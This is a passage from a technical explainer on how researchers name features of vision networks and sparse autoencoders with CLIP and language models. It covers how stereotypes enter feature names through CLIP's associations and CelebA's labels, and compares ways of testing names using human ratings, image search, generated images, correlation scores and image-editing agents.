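By CLIP's scores, "man" describes these images 60 times as well as "terrorist" does. But WPMI with λ = 1 would choose "terrorist", because that word fits this feature five times as well as it fits the average feature. "Man" would come first with any λ below about 0.74. If a feature's top images mostly show one group, the words the correction favours may include stereotypes about that group.

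Listing several names per feature can also bring in more stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress with occupations. With a minimum probability of 4 per cent, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the minimum to 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A researcher who publishes the lower-ranked names for each feature should expect similar words among them.

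Other data are unlikely to correct these associations during naming. *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews earlier studies of whether bias from a model's initial training affects later tasks. Some found no effect, and others found one mainly when the data for further training were scarce or biased. But CLIP's biases did affect zero-shot tasks, and feature naming is also zero-shot.

Studies that test the names themselves are hard to find. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes close. It compares ways of finding the SAE features responsible for stereotyped results in searches such as "violent person" and "burglar", using an SAE with 16,384 features trained on CLIP. Choosing features by their CLIP scores failed to pinpoint the relevant ones, which suggests that a good match with a word about people is weak evidence that a feature carries the corresponding information. The study tested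 bias removal, however, so it doesn't give a rate of wrong names.

Girrbach and colleagues studied social groups by matching features with a fixed list of topics. They trained SAEs on text embeddings of machine-written descriptions of the people in LAION-400M and compared each dictionary vector with the topics. They then used the features' activations to find the topics most strongly associated with each group. These included "basketball" and "assault/injury" for Black men, and "Islam", "data protection" and "hardware modding" for Middle Eastern women.

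The last two topics have no obvious connection with the descriptions of people that the SAEs learned from, so they may be poor matches. "Assault/injury" is harder to judge, because it could reflect what the descriptions said or be the nearest available topic for something else, such as contact sports. To find out, someone would have to read the descriptions that activate the features matched to it. These SAEs used a text encoder instead of CLIP, so the example illustrates the problem of a fixed list more than the effect of CLIP's associations.

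### What CelebA's labels do as names

CelebA's 40 labels are convenient for naming features of faces, but they mix several kinds of description. The last column gives examples of possible errors, not documented ones.

| Kind of label | Examples | What else might receive the label |
|---|---|---|
| Visible things | Eyeglasses, Wearing_Hat, Smiling | Goggles, a headscarf, bared teeth |
| Comparisons with an unstated norm | Big_Nose, Narrow_Eyes, Pale_Skin | A camera close to the face, East Asian faces, bright lighting |
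| Judgments and estimates | Attractive, Young | Heavy makeup, soft focus |
| A binary category | Male | Neckties, short hair |

A wrong name for a visible attribute is easy to discover. If a feature is named "eyeglasses", anyone can look at its top images and see whether the people are wearing them. If the feature actually responds to goggles, the wrong name does little harm.

"Attractive" is harder to check because it describes an annotator's opinion. Suppose a feature responds to soft lighting, annotators tend to label softly lit faces "Attractive", and CLIP tends to match those faces with the same word. The feature will then be more active on images with that label, and a comparison with CelebA's annotations will appear to confirm the name. If "soft lighting" were on the list, the feature might get that name instead. When "attractive" is the only word that fits, the feature is named for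 a judgment about the person even though it responds to a property of the photograph.

The list includes "Male" but no label for women, so a feature that responds to women's faces must get a name such as "heavy makeup", "wearing lipstick" or "no beard". These names would probably seem reasonable to someone looking at the top images, but none would reveal that the feature separates women from men. The list also has no label for people who are neither men nor women, and annotators assigned "Male" from appearance alone.

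CelebA has no labels for race, but a network can still learn features that track it. CLIP could name a feature for East Asian faces "narrow eyes" or "black hair". "Narrow eyes" repeats a stereotype, and "black hair" doesn't show that the feature tracks race.

### Raising "bearded", "glasses" and "blonde"

Names matter more when researchers use them to explain how a system treats people. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to predict CelebA's gender label from CLIP embeddings, with 1 for female and 0 for male. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.99 out of 1. They compared the activations of six named SAE features with the classifier's predictions. The features named "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses" showed clear gender associations, but "black", "hair" and "ginger" did not.

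To test whether these features could change the classifier's output, they started with a photograph of a woman and one of a man, raised the activation of one feature at a time, and turned the result back into a CLIP embedding. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, while raising "blonde" moved it towards female. "Glasses" had a smaller effect than "bearded".

The experiment is good evidence that the classifier responds to these three directions. In fact, for a classifier of this kind, the result follows from a short calculation. A single-layer classifier computes a weighted sum w · x + b and converts it into a probability. Raising feature j by an amount δ adds δdⱼ to the embedding, so the sum changes by

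δ (w · dⱼ)

This change is the same for every photograph unless the embedding is rescaled afterwards, so testing more faces would not make the evidence about the direction much stronger. The value of w · dⱼ is a clearer measure of the strength of each association than the levels at which the probabilities flatten out, because any probability flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that these levels help to measure that strength.

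The calculation doesn't involve the feature's name. To conclude that the classifier associates glasses with men, one has to assume that the feature represents glasses and nothing else related to gender. Suppose instead that its dictionary vector were

d = (direction for glasses) + 0.3 × (direction for men's faces)

and that the classifier ignored glasses completely but had a weight of −4 on the direction for men's faces. Raising the feature by 1 would change the sum by −1.2, which is enough to lower the probability of "female" from 50 to 23 per cent. The experiment would look the same, but the explanation would be wrong.

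Zaigrajew and colleagues checked the names by looking at the CelebA images that activated each feature most. Pictures of men wearing glasses would fit either explanation. CelebA's annotations allow a better test, which is to compare the feature's activation on men and women without glasses. If it is higher for the men, the feature contains some information about gender. The annotations could also show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on women who wear glasses, which would be more direct evidence of harm than the effect of artificially raising a feature.

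### Removing words and choosing neutral ones

The simplest remedy is to delete harmful words from the vocabulary. Words such as "criminal" and "terrorist" are strong candidates because they never correctly name anything visible in a face.

Deleting words for gender, ethnicity or religion is more questionable. A network may have learned a feature that separates people by ethnicity, and that may be the most important thing to know about it. Without the ethnic term, the feature would still get a name, perhaps "basketball" or "black hair", just as Rao and colleagues' bridge features were named "prague" and "lisbon" when "bridges" was missing from the vocabulary. An auditor who searched the names for signs of racial information would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the network had none.

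A researcher can avoid this by keeping sensitive terms on the list for matching but not publishing them automatically. If a sensitive term is the best match, the researcher marks the feature for review and leaves it unnamed until someone has checked what it responds to. This takes time, and many features in a face network could need review. Reviewers will also see offensive matches that readers won't.

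Adding neutral words to the vocabulary is often more useful than removing harmful ones, as the effect of "child" in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests. For features of people, useful additions include words for clothing, hairstyles, expressions, lighting and camera angles. "Headscarf" is a better name than "Muslim" for a feature that responds to headscarves, because it describes what is visible. But if the feature also responds to other signs of religion, such as prayer beads and mosques, the neutral name makes the feature seem less biased than it is.

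Words can also carry gender in their grammar. In Spanish, "enfermera" means a female nurse and "enfermero" a male one, so a list with only the first would give a feature for nurses a female name. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) audited four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages and found that grammatical gender was one of the factors shaping their biases. Lists that mix languages should therefore include both forms under one label.

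### Debiasing the embeddings

Another approach is to remove gender from the embeddings before matching. If g is a vector of length one that represents the difference between women and men, each word embedding T becomes

T′ = T − (T · g) g

This can have the opposite of the intended effect when the researcher uses cosine similarity. In the invented example below, the three numbers in each embedding represent gender, aprons and everything else. The feature responds only to aprons, so its vector is (0, 1, 0).

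| Word | Embedding | Cosine with the feature | Cosine after removing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | (0.20, 0.40, 0.89) | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| woman | (0.80, 0.30, 0.52) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The correction would change the feature's name from "kitchen" to "woman", because removing gender takes away most of what "woman" means and its association with aprons makes up a larger part of what is left. The researcher can prevent this by leaving words that refer to gender unchanged, or by dividing by the original length of each word's embedding. With the second solution, no word could match a feature that represented only gender, so finding such features would require a separate run with the original embeddings.

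Choosing g is also hard. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings have different biases. The image embeddings showed a significant association between men and careers, while the significant biases in the text embeddings concerned race and the association between gender and science. A gender direction estimated from text may therefore miss associations in the dictionary vectors of an SAE trained on images.

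Retraining the model to reduce one bias can increase another. Hamidieh and colleagues found that DebiasCLIP, a CLIP model altered to reduce gender bias, had the least gender bias of their four models but the most racial bias. It associated Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" more strongly than the original CLIP did. But *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* cites a method for a Portuguese CLIP that reduced four types of bias by up to 98 per cent without lowering accuracy. Neither result shows how feature names would change.

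Removing the sensitive features from an SAE can also make CLIP less useful. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* reports that switching off features and then reconstructing the embedding noticeably reduced performance. Its alternative, which projects the unwanted information out of the original embedding, preserved more performance.

### Checking activations by group

The most direct way to test a name such as "woman" is to measure the feature on annotated images. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) uses FairFace's labels this way to find SAE features related to gender, age and race, without relying on names.

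Comparing the groups' averages is not enough. Suppose the apron feature is active on the following shares of images, which are again invented.

| | Wearing an apron | No apron |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 85% | 4% |
| Men | 82% | 3% |

If 20 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men in the dataset wear aprons, the feature is active on 20 per cent of all women and 7 per cent of all men. A researcher who saw only these percentages might accept the name "woman". The full table shows that the feature responds to aprons and hardly at all to gender.

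This test needs enough images in each cell, and informative images may be rare. By Yan and colleagues' formula, a rate measured on 40 images of men in aprons is accurate only to within about 21 percentage points. FairFace would not help, because its images are cropped to the face. Radford and colleagues also point out that the dataset leaves out large demographic groups entirely.

The annotations can be wrong or disputed. Two people who labelled race or ethnicity in Girrbach and colleagues' images agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they often disagreed about who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues also found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If such a classifier labelled people as women because they wore aprons,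 a check based on its labels would wrongly support the name "woman" for a feature that responds to aprons.

Researchers can sometimes study bias without relying on feature names. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses SAE features to find biases in image datasets, such as sea turtles appearing mostly on beaches. A language model describes each feature only to help people read the results. A feature counts as a bias for a class if it is unusually active on that class's images but isn't essential for recognising the class. A wrong description can therefore mislead a reader without changing which features the method selects.

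The method still uses CLIP to determine what is essential to a class, by scoring the class name against images with the relevant region hidden or shown alone. For a class such as "nurse", hiding a woman's face might lower the score because CLIP associates nurses with women. The method could then treat women's faces as essential to recognising nurses and leave them off the list of biases.

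## Testing the names and comparing them with free-form descriptions

A feature's name is a prediction about which images activate it, including images that nobody has looked at yet. If "apron" is correct, the feature should be active on images that show aprons and inactive on images that don't. Comparing its activations on people with and without aprons is one way to test this prediction.

### What a correct name predicts

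Two rates measure how well a name meets this requirement. The fit rate is the share of the feature's active images that show the attribute. The response rate is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls the fit rate "recall" and the response rate "precision", but Yan and colleagues use "recall" for the response rate.

In the invented example below, a feature is active on exactly the 100 broad grins in a set of 10,000 images.

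| Name | Images that the name describes | Fit rate | Response rate | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broad grin | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| smiling | 2,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| child with a broad grin | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.20 |

Only the response rate shows that "smiling" is too general, and only the fit rate shows that "child with a broad grin" is too specific. Someone who looks at the feature's top images sees the fit rate alone, so "smiling" seems as good as "broad grin", and even "face" would get 100 per cent.

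Many naming errors lower one rate more than the other. If a feature responds to both rockets and mushrooms, "rocket" has a low fit rate because it leaves out the mushrooms. If a feature responds only to black hats, "hat" has a low response rate. The name "cow" for the grass feature has a high fit rate on the feature's top images, but cows in barns would lower its response rate.

CLIP's score can't independently check a name that CLIP chose. Testing the name on new images would reveal matches that arose by chance, but CLIP would repeat its own mistakes on those images. Researchers have therefore tested names with human raters, existing annotations, image searches, image generators and language models.

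### Ratings of the most activating images

The most common test is to show people a feature's top images and ask whether the name fits. In Oikarinen and Weng's ratings of 500 features, CLIP-Dissect's names scored an average of 65.5 per cent.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, ran a larger comparison to test Describe-and-Dissect, their method for writing short descriptions instead of choosing words from a list. They picked 200 features from each of four layers in a ResNet-50 and 50 from each of four layers in a ResNet-18. Three crowdworkers saw each feature's ten most activating images with four descriptions, rated each from 1 to 5 and chose the best.

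| Method | Average rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Average rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect's advantage is large and consistent across the two networks. However, the workers saw images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected from a set that included crops around the regions of strong activation, while CLIP-Dissect had chosen its names without those crops. The study also measured only the fit rate. The study provides good evidence that people find the written descriptions more fitting for the top images, but weaker evidence that the descriptions predict activations on other images.

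Rao and colleagues tested whether names are better when the cosine between the dictionary vector and the word is high. They sampled SAE features with high, intermediate and low cosines and collected each feature's top images from ImageNet, Places365 (a collection of scenes) and CC3M. People rated whether the images had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. The images had less in common when the cosine was lower, which supports withholding names from poorly matched features. Some features with very consistent images still had inaccurate names.

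The SAE features received better ratings for both consistency and names than CLIP's own units, which were named with CLIP-Dissect. Because the two groups differed in both the features and the naming method, the result doesn't show that direction matching gives better names than activation matching.

Wittenmayer and colleagues hid CFM's names from annotators and asked them to write their own, since people may accept a plausible name because they have just read it. For each of 908 features, five annotators saw the top five images, with the active regions marked, and described them in one or two words. A sentence encoder then measured how similar the annotators' words were to CFM's names. The similarity was clearly higher than for names drawn at random (p < 10⁻¹⁵). With so many features, though, even a modest improvement over random names can produce a tiny p-value, so this result doesn't show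 how many of the names are right.

Researchers can test both rates with existing annotations instead of new raters. Rao and colleagues measured how much their named features overlapped with the SUN Attributes labels. This overlap falls whenever a named feature is active without its attribute or the features miss an attribute. It was 18.3 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for CLIP alone and 15.7 per cent reported for an earlier method in a similar test. Because the overlap describes a whole set of features, it can't show whether a particular name is right.

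### Searching for images by name

A researcher can measure the response rate by collecting images that fit a name and running them through the network. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used Google Images for this. They trained a version of ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of scene from ADE20K, a dataset with detailed object annotations, and named the 64 features in one of its last layers with three methods:

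- CLIP-Dissect used its usual list of 20,000 words.
- GPT-4 received lists of the annotated objects in images that did and didn't activate a feature, and described the difference.
- Concept Induction used formal logic to search about two million categories from Wikipedia. It looked for a category, or a combination of categories, that covered the images with at least 80 per cent of the feature's maximum activation and excluded those with at most 20 per cent.

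The test had two stages. A name passed the first if at least 80 per cent of the images found using that name activated the feature. In the second, Dalal and colleagues used a statistical test on images they had set aside to check whether the feature's activations were higher for its own name than for the other names. For example, one feature, named "cross walk", was active on 88.7 per cent of the crosswalk images and 28.9 per cent of the others in the first stage, and on 43 of 47 crosswalk images in the second.

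| Method | Features that passed the first stage | Features that passed both stages | Different names among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Dalal and colleagues compare the methods by the number of different names each produced, and conclude that Concept Induction performed best. GPT-4 named more features, 25 of the 64, and a repeated name isn't necessarily wrong, because several features can respond to the same thing. CLIP-Dissect came last by both counts and named only one feature in eight. But it was the only method that didn't use ADE20K's object annotations, and the test covered a single small layer.

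The second stage is stricter than the first. A feature that was active on every image would pass the first stage, whatever its name. The second stage would reject it, but that stage tests only whether activations differ between matching images and other images, not by how much. Two of Concept Induction's names passed even though their features were only slightly more active on matching images than on others.

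Search results can also make a correct name look worse than it is. Most of the crosswalk images shown as failing to activate the feature were computer-generated, but the network had learned from photographs. Another of these images showed mostly sky and a sign.

### Generating images from a name

CoSy, the test that Kopf and colleagues developed, generates the images instead of searching for them. This makes it possible to test a description that few existing images match. It has three steps:

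1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produces images with the feature's name as the prompt.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually from the validation set of the data it was trained on.
3. Two scores compare the feature's activations on the two sets.

The first score, AUC, is the share of all pairs of a generated and a control image in which the generated one activates the feature more. A value of 0.5 is what a random name would get, and 1 is perfect. The second is the difference in average activation, which CoSy expresses in standard deviations of the control activations:

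MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

Kopf and colleagues first tested CoSy on output units, whose correct names they knew, and found that it could tell a correct name from an unrelated one. With 50 units from each of four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated images activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class.

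They then tested names for 50 hidden features near the end of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC. The INVERT method chooses names from the labels of an annotated dataset.

| Network | Trained on | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
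| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect does well in most of the networks, perhaps partly because Kopf and colleagues added the dataset's class names to its 20,000 words, which should help with features so close to the output. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses the label with the highest AUC on real images, and CoSy scores labels on almost the same quantity.

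MILAN's scores are close to those of random names. It often wrote phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which an image generator can't depict reliably. A low score for "nothing" seems fair, because the phrase predicts no activations. But "white areas" might describe a feature correctly, and its score may be low because the generator failed to draw it.

In a ResNet-18, all the methods scored lower for features in earlier layers. Kopf and colleagues also tested FALCON on this network, and its AUC was around 0.5. FALCON normally names only features with exceptionally strong activations, so a random sample of features may have put it at a disadvantage.

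CoSy can miss naming errors caused by things that often appear together. If a grass feature is named "cow", the generator will probably draw cows in a field, and the grass will activate the feature, giving the wrong name a high score. "Zebra" would also score highly for a stripes feature, since pictures of zebras show stripes. A researcher who suspects such an error can generate images of cows in barns and of fields without cows, but can't derive these prompts from the name alone.

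CoSy isn't fully independent of CLIP either. Stable Diffusion XL uses CLIP text encoders to encode its prompts, and Kopf and colleagues chose the prompt wording by using CLIP to compare generated images with real ones.

### Which scores detect a bad name

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 of the many test scores in use to help determine which can be trusted. It writes each score as a function of the same two lists. One list contains the feature's activation on every image. The other records whether each image shows the attribute, according to people, annotations or a model.

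The paper then changes the second list in two ways. Removing half of the attribute's labels at random imitates a name that is too specific. Adding as many false labels as there are true ones imitates a name that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases, so a score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90 per cent of the features, both real and simulated.

The table gives, for selected scores, the percentage of real features on which each score fell. The last column comes from a separate test on units whose correct names are known. It measures how well each score ranks correct names above wrong ones, where 1 is best.

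| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels | Ranking of right names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Response rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
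| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Fit rate | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

Only the first five measures pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of the fit and response rates, and AUPRC summarises the two rates over all cutoffs. The fit rate, which most human studies measure, never falls when the name becomes too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports the result for WPMI as inconclusive because it depends on the settings.

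The failures mostly come from rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 50,000 images, and a name describes only 25 of those 50. The other 25 are such a small share of the remaining images that the AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.9998, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters for SAEs, whose features are usually active on few images.

Correlation has the best ranking of right names. If aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 when the image shows the attribute and 0 when it doesn't, then

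r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (N σₐ σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the averages over all N images, and σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations. The score uses the activations themselves, so the researcher doesn't have to decide when a feature counts as active. In the broad-grin example, where each activation is 1 or 0, the correlation is 1 for "broad grin", 0.20 for "smiling" and 0.45 for "child with a broad grin".

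Cosine similarity does well here but was the worst of CLIP-Dissect's four scores, probably because it gave too much weight to weak activations there. Here the labels are 1 and 0, so weak activations on images without the attribute add nothing to the dot product. Cosine similarity still has the weakness that, unlike correlation, it changes when you add the same amount to all of a feature's activations.

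Calculating correlation requires a label for every image in a representative sample, which is a lot of work. Some researchers label fewer images by taking half from the feature's strongest activations and half at random. With 25 images in each half, this shortcut lowered the ranking score from 0.88 to 0.66, and correlation no longer reliably detected names that were too general. Suppose "smiling" is too general for a feature but describes only 2 per cent of all images. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 25 random images shows a smile, in which case they provide no evidence that the name is too general.

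Tests on generated images tend to favour names that are too specific. The researcher knows that the generated images should show the attribute but doesn't know which control images also show it, so only scores with this bias are available. Ratings of top images favour names that are too general, so the two methods can complement each other.

A score that passes both tests still can't correct wrong labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats passing as a minimum requirement. It also recommends testing a name on different images from those used to choose it, since a name can fit the original images by chance.

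### A language model as the judge

Wittenmayer and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, to compare CFM's names with those from the SAEs of Rao and colleagues and of Zaigrajew and colleagues. For each photograph in the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they took the names of each system's ten most active features. They gave gpt-5-mini the photograph with one name at a time, and it output whether anything in the photograph looked like the named concept.

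The percentage of accepted names isn't comparable between systems because their vocabularies differ. If a system has many names for common things such as people and tables, some will be right by chance. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore also had the model judge ten random names from each system for every photograph.

| System | Increase in accepted names over random names |
|---|---|
| CFM | 42.8 percentage points |
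| Matryoshka SAE (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | 26.2 percentage points |
| SAE of Rao and colleagues | 20.4 percentage points |

CFM has a clear lead, but the systems compared also differ in their training data, SAEs and vocabularies, so the lead can't be attributed to the naming rule alone. To isolate the rule's effect, a researcher would have to name the same features by each rule.

The random baseline may also favour CFM. If a feature for people is among the ten most active in half of the photographs, "person" will often be right simply because COCO contains many people, but a random draw from thousands of features will hardly ever select it. For the other two systems, Wittenmayer and colleagues subtracted each feature's average activation before choosing the top ten, as the original methods do, which makes features that are active everywhere less likely to be chosen. A stricter baseline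 would give each photograph the top ten names from a different photograph, so that common names would appear as often in the baseline as in the real lists.

The test measures the fit rate, because the judge is given only the names of active features. The question is also lenient, because a thing only has to look like the concept. A feature for a lumpy texture could pass with the name "pigs knuckles" if the texture resembled them. Still, an automated judge can check far more names than human raters can, and it doesn't have to rely on CLIP's scores.

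### Writing a description instead of choosing a word

MILAN was an early alternative to choosing names from a list. People described what the most activating image regions of 20,000 features had in common, and a captioning model learned to write similar descriptions. The model writes the phrase with the highest WPMI for a new feature's 15 most activating images. Bai and colleagues point out that the training set is fairly small, so the descriptions can be poor for networks that differ from those in it.

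Human descriptions are also hard to use as correct answers. Bai and colleagues scored several methods against the descriptions collected for MILAN, and found that calling every feature "depictions" scored better than any of the methods. They suggest that the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word was the safest match.

Describe-and-Dissect uses existing models and needs no training of its own. It works as follows:

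1. It adds crops of the most strongly activating regions to the probe images.
2. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each of the feature's top images.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the captions and writes five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common.
4. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each candidate, and the network processes all 50.
5. The method chooses the candidate with the highest score:

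score(j) = (N − rank of candidate j) × (similarity of its images to the feature's top images)

N is the number of candidates, and the candidate whose images activate the feature most has rank 1. CLIP measures the similarity, so it affects the result even though it doesn't supply the words.

Most of the quality comes from the captions and the summary, and choosing among the candidates in step 5 adds little. In a study with 400 ratings, the first candidate averaged 3.84 out of 5, and the chosen one averaged 3.97. The choice made no difference in the first layer, possibly because the candidates were too similar. In one case where it helped, step 5 replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings".

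A word from a list is sometimes as good as a free description, or better. Bai and colleagues described the output units of a ResNet-50 and used a sentence encoder to compare the descriptions with the true class names. MILAN scored 0.279 and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.459. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.447 when CLIP chose a word from the list of 20,000 for each image instead of BLIP writing a caption. Oikarinen and Weng reported 0.526 for CLIP-Dissect, also with 20,000 common words. The set-ups may differ, but a short name is probably an advantage when the correct answer is also short. Bai and colleagues found that single words were much more limiting in the hidden layers.

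Captions can leave out the relevant attribute. If BLIP writes "a zebra in a field" for ten images, GPT-3.5 can't determine from those captions that the feature responds to stripes. GPT-4 had a similar problem in Dalal and colleagues' study, where it received only lists of objects. A multimodal language model can process the images directly, as MedGemma did with the chest X-rays, so it can name an attribute that no caption mentions, although it may still describe the most obvious object instead.

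A feature can have a fluent description but no useful content. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a network that classifies satellite images by type of land. In one late layer, 41.7 per cent of the features had descriptions related to fishing. Removing all of these features did not change the accuracy for any type of land, while removing the 29.7 per cent with descriptions of pink or purple lowered the average accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing features are irrelevant to the task.

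These features may never be active on satellite images. The probe set also included ImageNet and Broden, so the descriptions may come from weak responses to ordinary photographs. Measuring the features' activations on satellite images would settle this. The large drop after removing the pink and purple features doesn't show that their descriptions are right either, because removing the same number of other active features might have caused a similar drop.

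### Agents that edit images

A single description based on top images can't separate attributes that always appear together. An agent can try to separate them by running experiments. In 2024, Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent built on a multimodal language model. It proposes an explanation for a feature, generates or edits images to test it, looks at the new activations and revises the explanation.

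Suppose a feature has the name "glasses", and its activation is 6.0 on a photograph of a bearded man wearing glasses. The agent removes the glasses, and the activation falls to 5.6. It restores them and removes the beard, and the activation falls to 0.5. These invented numbers would suggest that "beard" is a better name. Repeating both edits on n photographs would give an average effect for each attribute:

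effect = (1/n) Σ [activation with the attribute − activation without it]

Changing only one attribute in a photograph gives stronger evidence for a feature's name than comparing photographs of different people, because those also differ in the person's age, the lighting and the background. But image-editing tools often change more than instructed. Removing a beard could also make the face look younger or more feminine, and either change might cause the feature's activation to fall. The researcher should therefore inspect the edited images, especially when the name concerns a social group.

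An agent can also stop too early or test only explanations it already considers likely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists MAIA's own evaluation as a variation on the difference in average activation, measured on generated images. Such scores tend to favour names that are too specific, so high-scoring descriptions from the agent should also be checked on real images.

### Cost, repeatability and bias

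The simplest fixed-list methods are much faster than those that write free-form descriptions. MILAN took 55 minutes to describe the five ResNet-50 layers that CLIP-Dissect named in under four minutes. Describe-and-Dissect generates 50 images per feature, or 102,400 for the 2,048 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, and also needs captions and calls to a language model. Skipping its last selection step avoids generating these images but loses the small improvement in ratings. An agent may need several rounds of images for each feature. AnyBottle, a method from 2026, reduces the work by naming only the few features that a task uses.

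Fixed-list methods are also easier to repeat, as long as the list, the CLIP model and any probe images stay the same. A language model can word its descriptions differently each time. Dalal and colleagues set GPT-4 to choose the most probable word at each step, but note that small variations can remain because of how the hardware performs the calculations. If a company withdraws or updates a hosted model, other researchers may be unable to reproduce the descriptions.

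Free-form descriptions are also harder to compare between runs because their wording varies. If a feature is named "beard" in one run and "goatee" in the next, the researcher can see from the prepared list how the two names are related. The free-form descriptions "men with facial hair" and "rugged outdoor portraits" could refer to the same feature or to two different ones. Comparing such descriptions, or using them to count how many features represent an attribute, requires a judgement by a person or another model.

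Free-form methods replace CLIP's biases with those of the models that write the descriptions. A captioning model trained on web images may also emphasise objects over attributes, and a language model may describe a common theme even when the captions have none. For features of people, a model could repeat a stereotype, or omit ethnicity when the feature does respond to it. A fixed list lets anyone check which words were available, which isn't possible with a language model, although keeping the captions and all the candidate descriptions would make some errors easier to trace.

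### Using a list and descriptions together

Combining the two approaches makes sense because they fail in different ways. A fixed list gives comparable names for thousands of features with little work. Free-form descriptions take more work and are harder to repeat, but they can use words that the list lacks.

A researcher could first match every feature to the list and keep the five best words. Bai and colleagues note that their selection step can choose between candidates from other methods, including CLIP-Dissect. If the five words were "zebra", "striped", "safari", "fabric" and "barcode", the researcher could test the feature on generated images of each. The fabric and barcode images don't contain zebras, so they would help show whether the feature responds only to zebras or to stripes in general.

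Written descriptions are most useful for features with weak or unstable matches, and for features of people where a wrong name could do harm. If 300 of 2,048 features needed a description, Describe-and-Dissect would generate 15,000 images instead of 102,400. An agent could then examine the few features that still have two plausible names.

The descriptions can also improve the list. For the bridge feature named "prague", a captioning model might write "stone bridges with arches", which would suggest adding "arch bridge". Matching the features again would correct this name and any others with the same problem, and the final names would still come from one published vocabulary.

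The researcher can then compare "prague", "arch bridge" and the full description on new images that people have labeled for each one. The images should include scenes of Prague without arch bridges, arch bridges in other places, and a random sample of ordinary photographs. The best name is the one whose labels correlate most strongly with the feature's activations, whether it came from the list or from a language model.
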